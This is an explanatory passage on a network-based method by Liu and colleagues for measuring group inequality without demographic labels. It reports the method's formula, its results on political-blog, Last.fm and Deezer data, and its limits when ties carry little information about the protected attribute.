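Labels are often the hardest item to get, because people may not want to disclose their race or religion and the law may forbid an organisation to ask. Liu and colleagues use ties as a substitute. Their method places each person in an abstract space so that people with ties to each other are close together, and then gives every pair a similarity score. It replaces each person's outcome with an average over the whole population, in which similar people count for more:

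ȳᵢ = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼyⱼ / Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ

Here yⱼ is person j's outcome and Kᵢⱼ is the weight based on the similarity of i and j. The last step applies a standard economic inequality index to these averages. If similarity were 1 within each group and 0 between groups, every average would be a group average and the result would be ordinary between-group inequality. The method never assigns anyone to a group, though its inventors say this isn't a formal guarantee of privacy.

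The method worked well where ties followed the attribute closely. Among the political blogs, using it to redistribute favourable labels cut the measured inequality between parties from 0.85 to 0.04, but changed 32% of the labels. When the researchers used it to choose seeds for spreading a message in the same network, it also gave lower inequality between the parties than three other methods for every number of seeds they tried.

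Ties also reflect attributes that don't need protection, such as a shared hobby. Liu and colleagues calculate how much this can distort the result in a simplified case with two equal groups. If 80% of one group and 20% of the other get a favourable outcome, the true inequality on their scale is 0.36. If irrelevant attributes shape similarity as strongly as the sensitive one does, the measured value could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.52. It could be as high as 0.25 even if both groups had the same rate of favourable outcomes.

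The method's results on the two music services depended on how closely ties in the network followed group membership. The task was to recommend music that users would like while showing each item about equally to different groups. On Last.fm, where ties closely follow country, the method balanced these goals better than equalising exposure across all individuals did, but not as well as a method that used each user's country. On Deezer, where ties are almost unrelated to gender, it did no better than equalising exposure across individuals and far worse than a method that used gender labels.

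Liu and colleagues blame the sparsity of Deezer's network, where users have fewer than 7 ties on average, compared with about 12 on Last.fm. But more ties of the same kind would probably not have helped much, since they would have been just as uninformative about gender. An organisation with no gender labels can't calculate assortativity, so it would have to ask at least some users for their gender to find out whether it needed to ask the rest.
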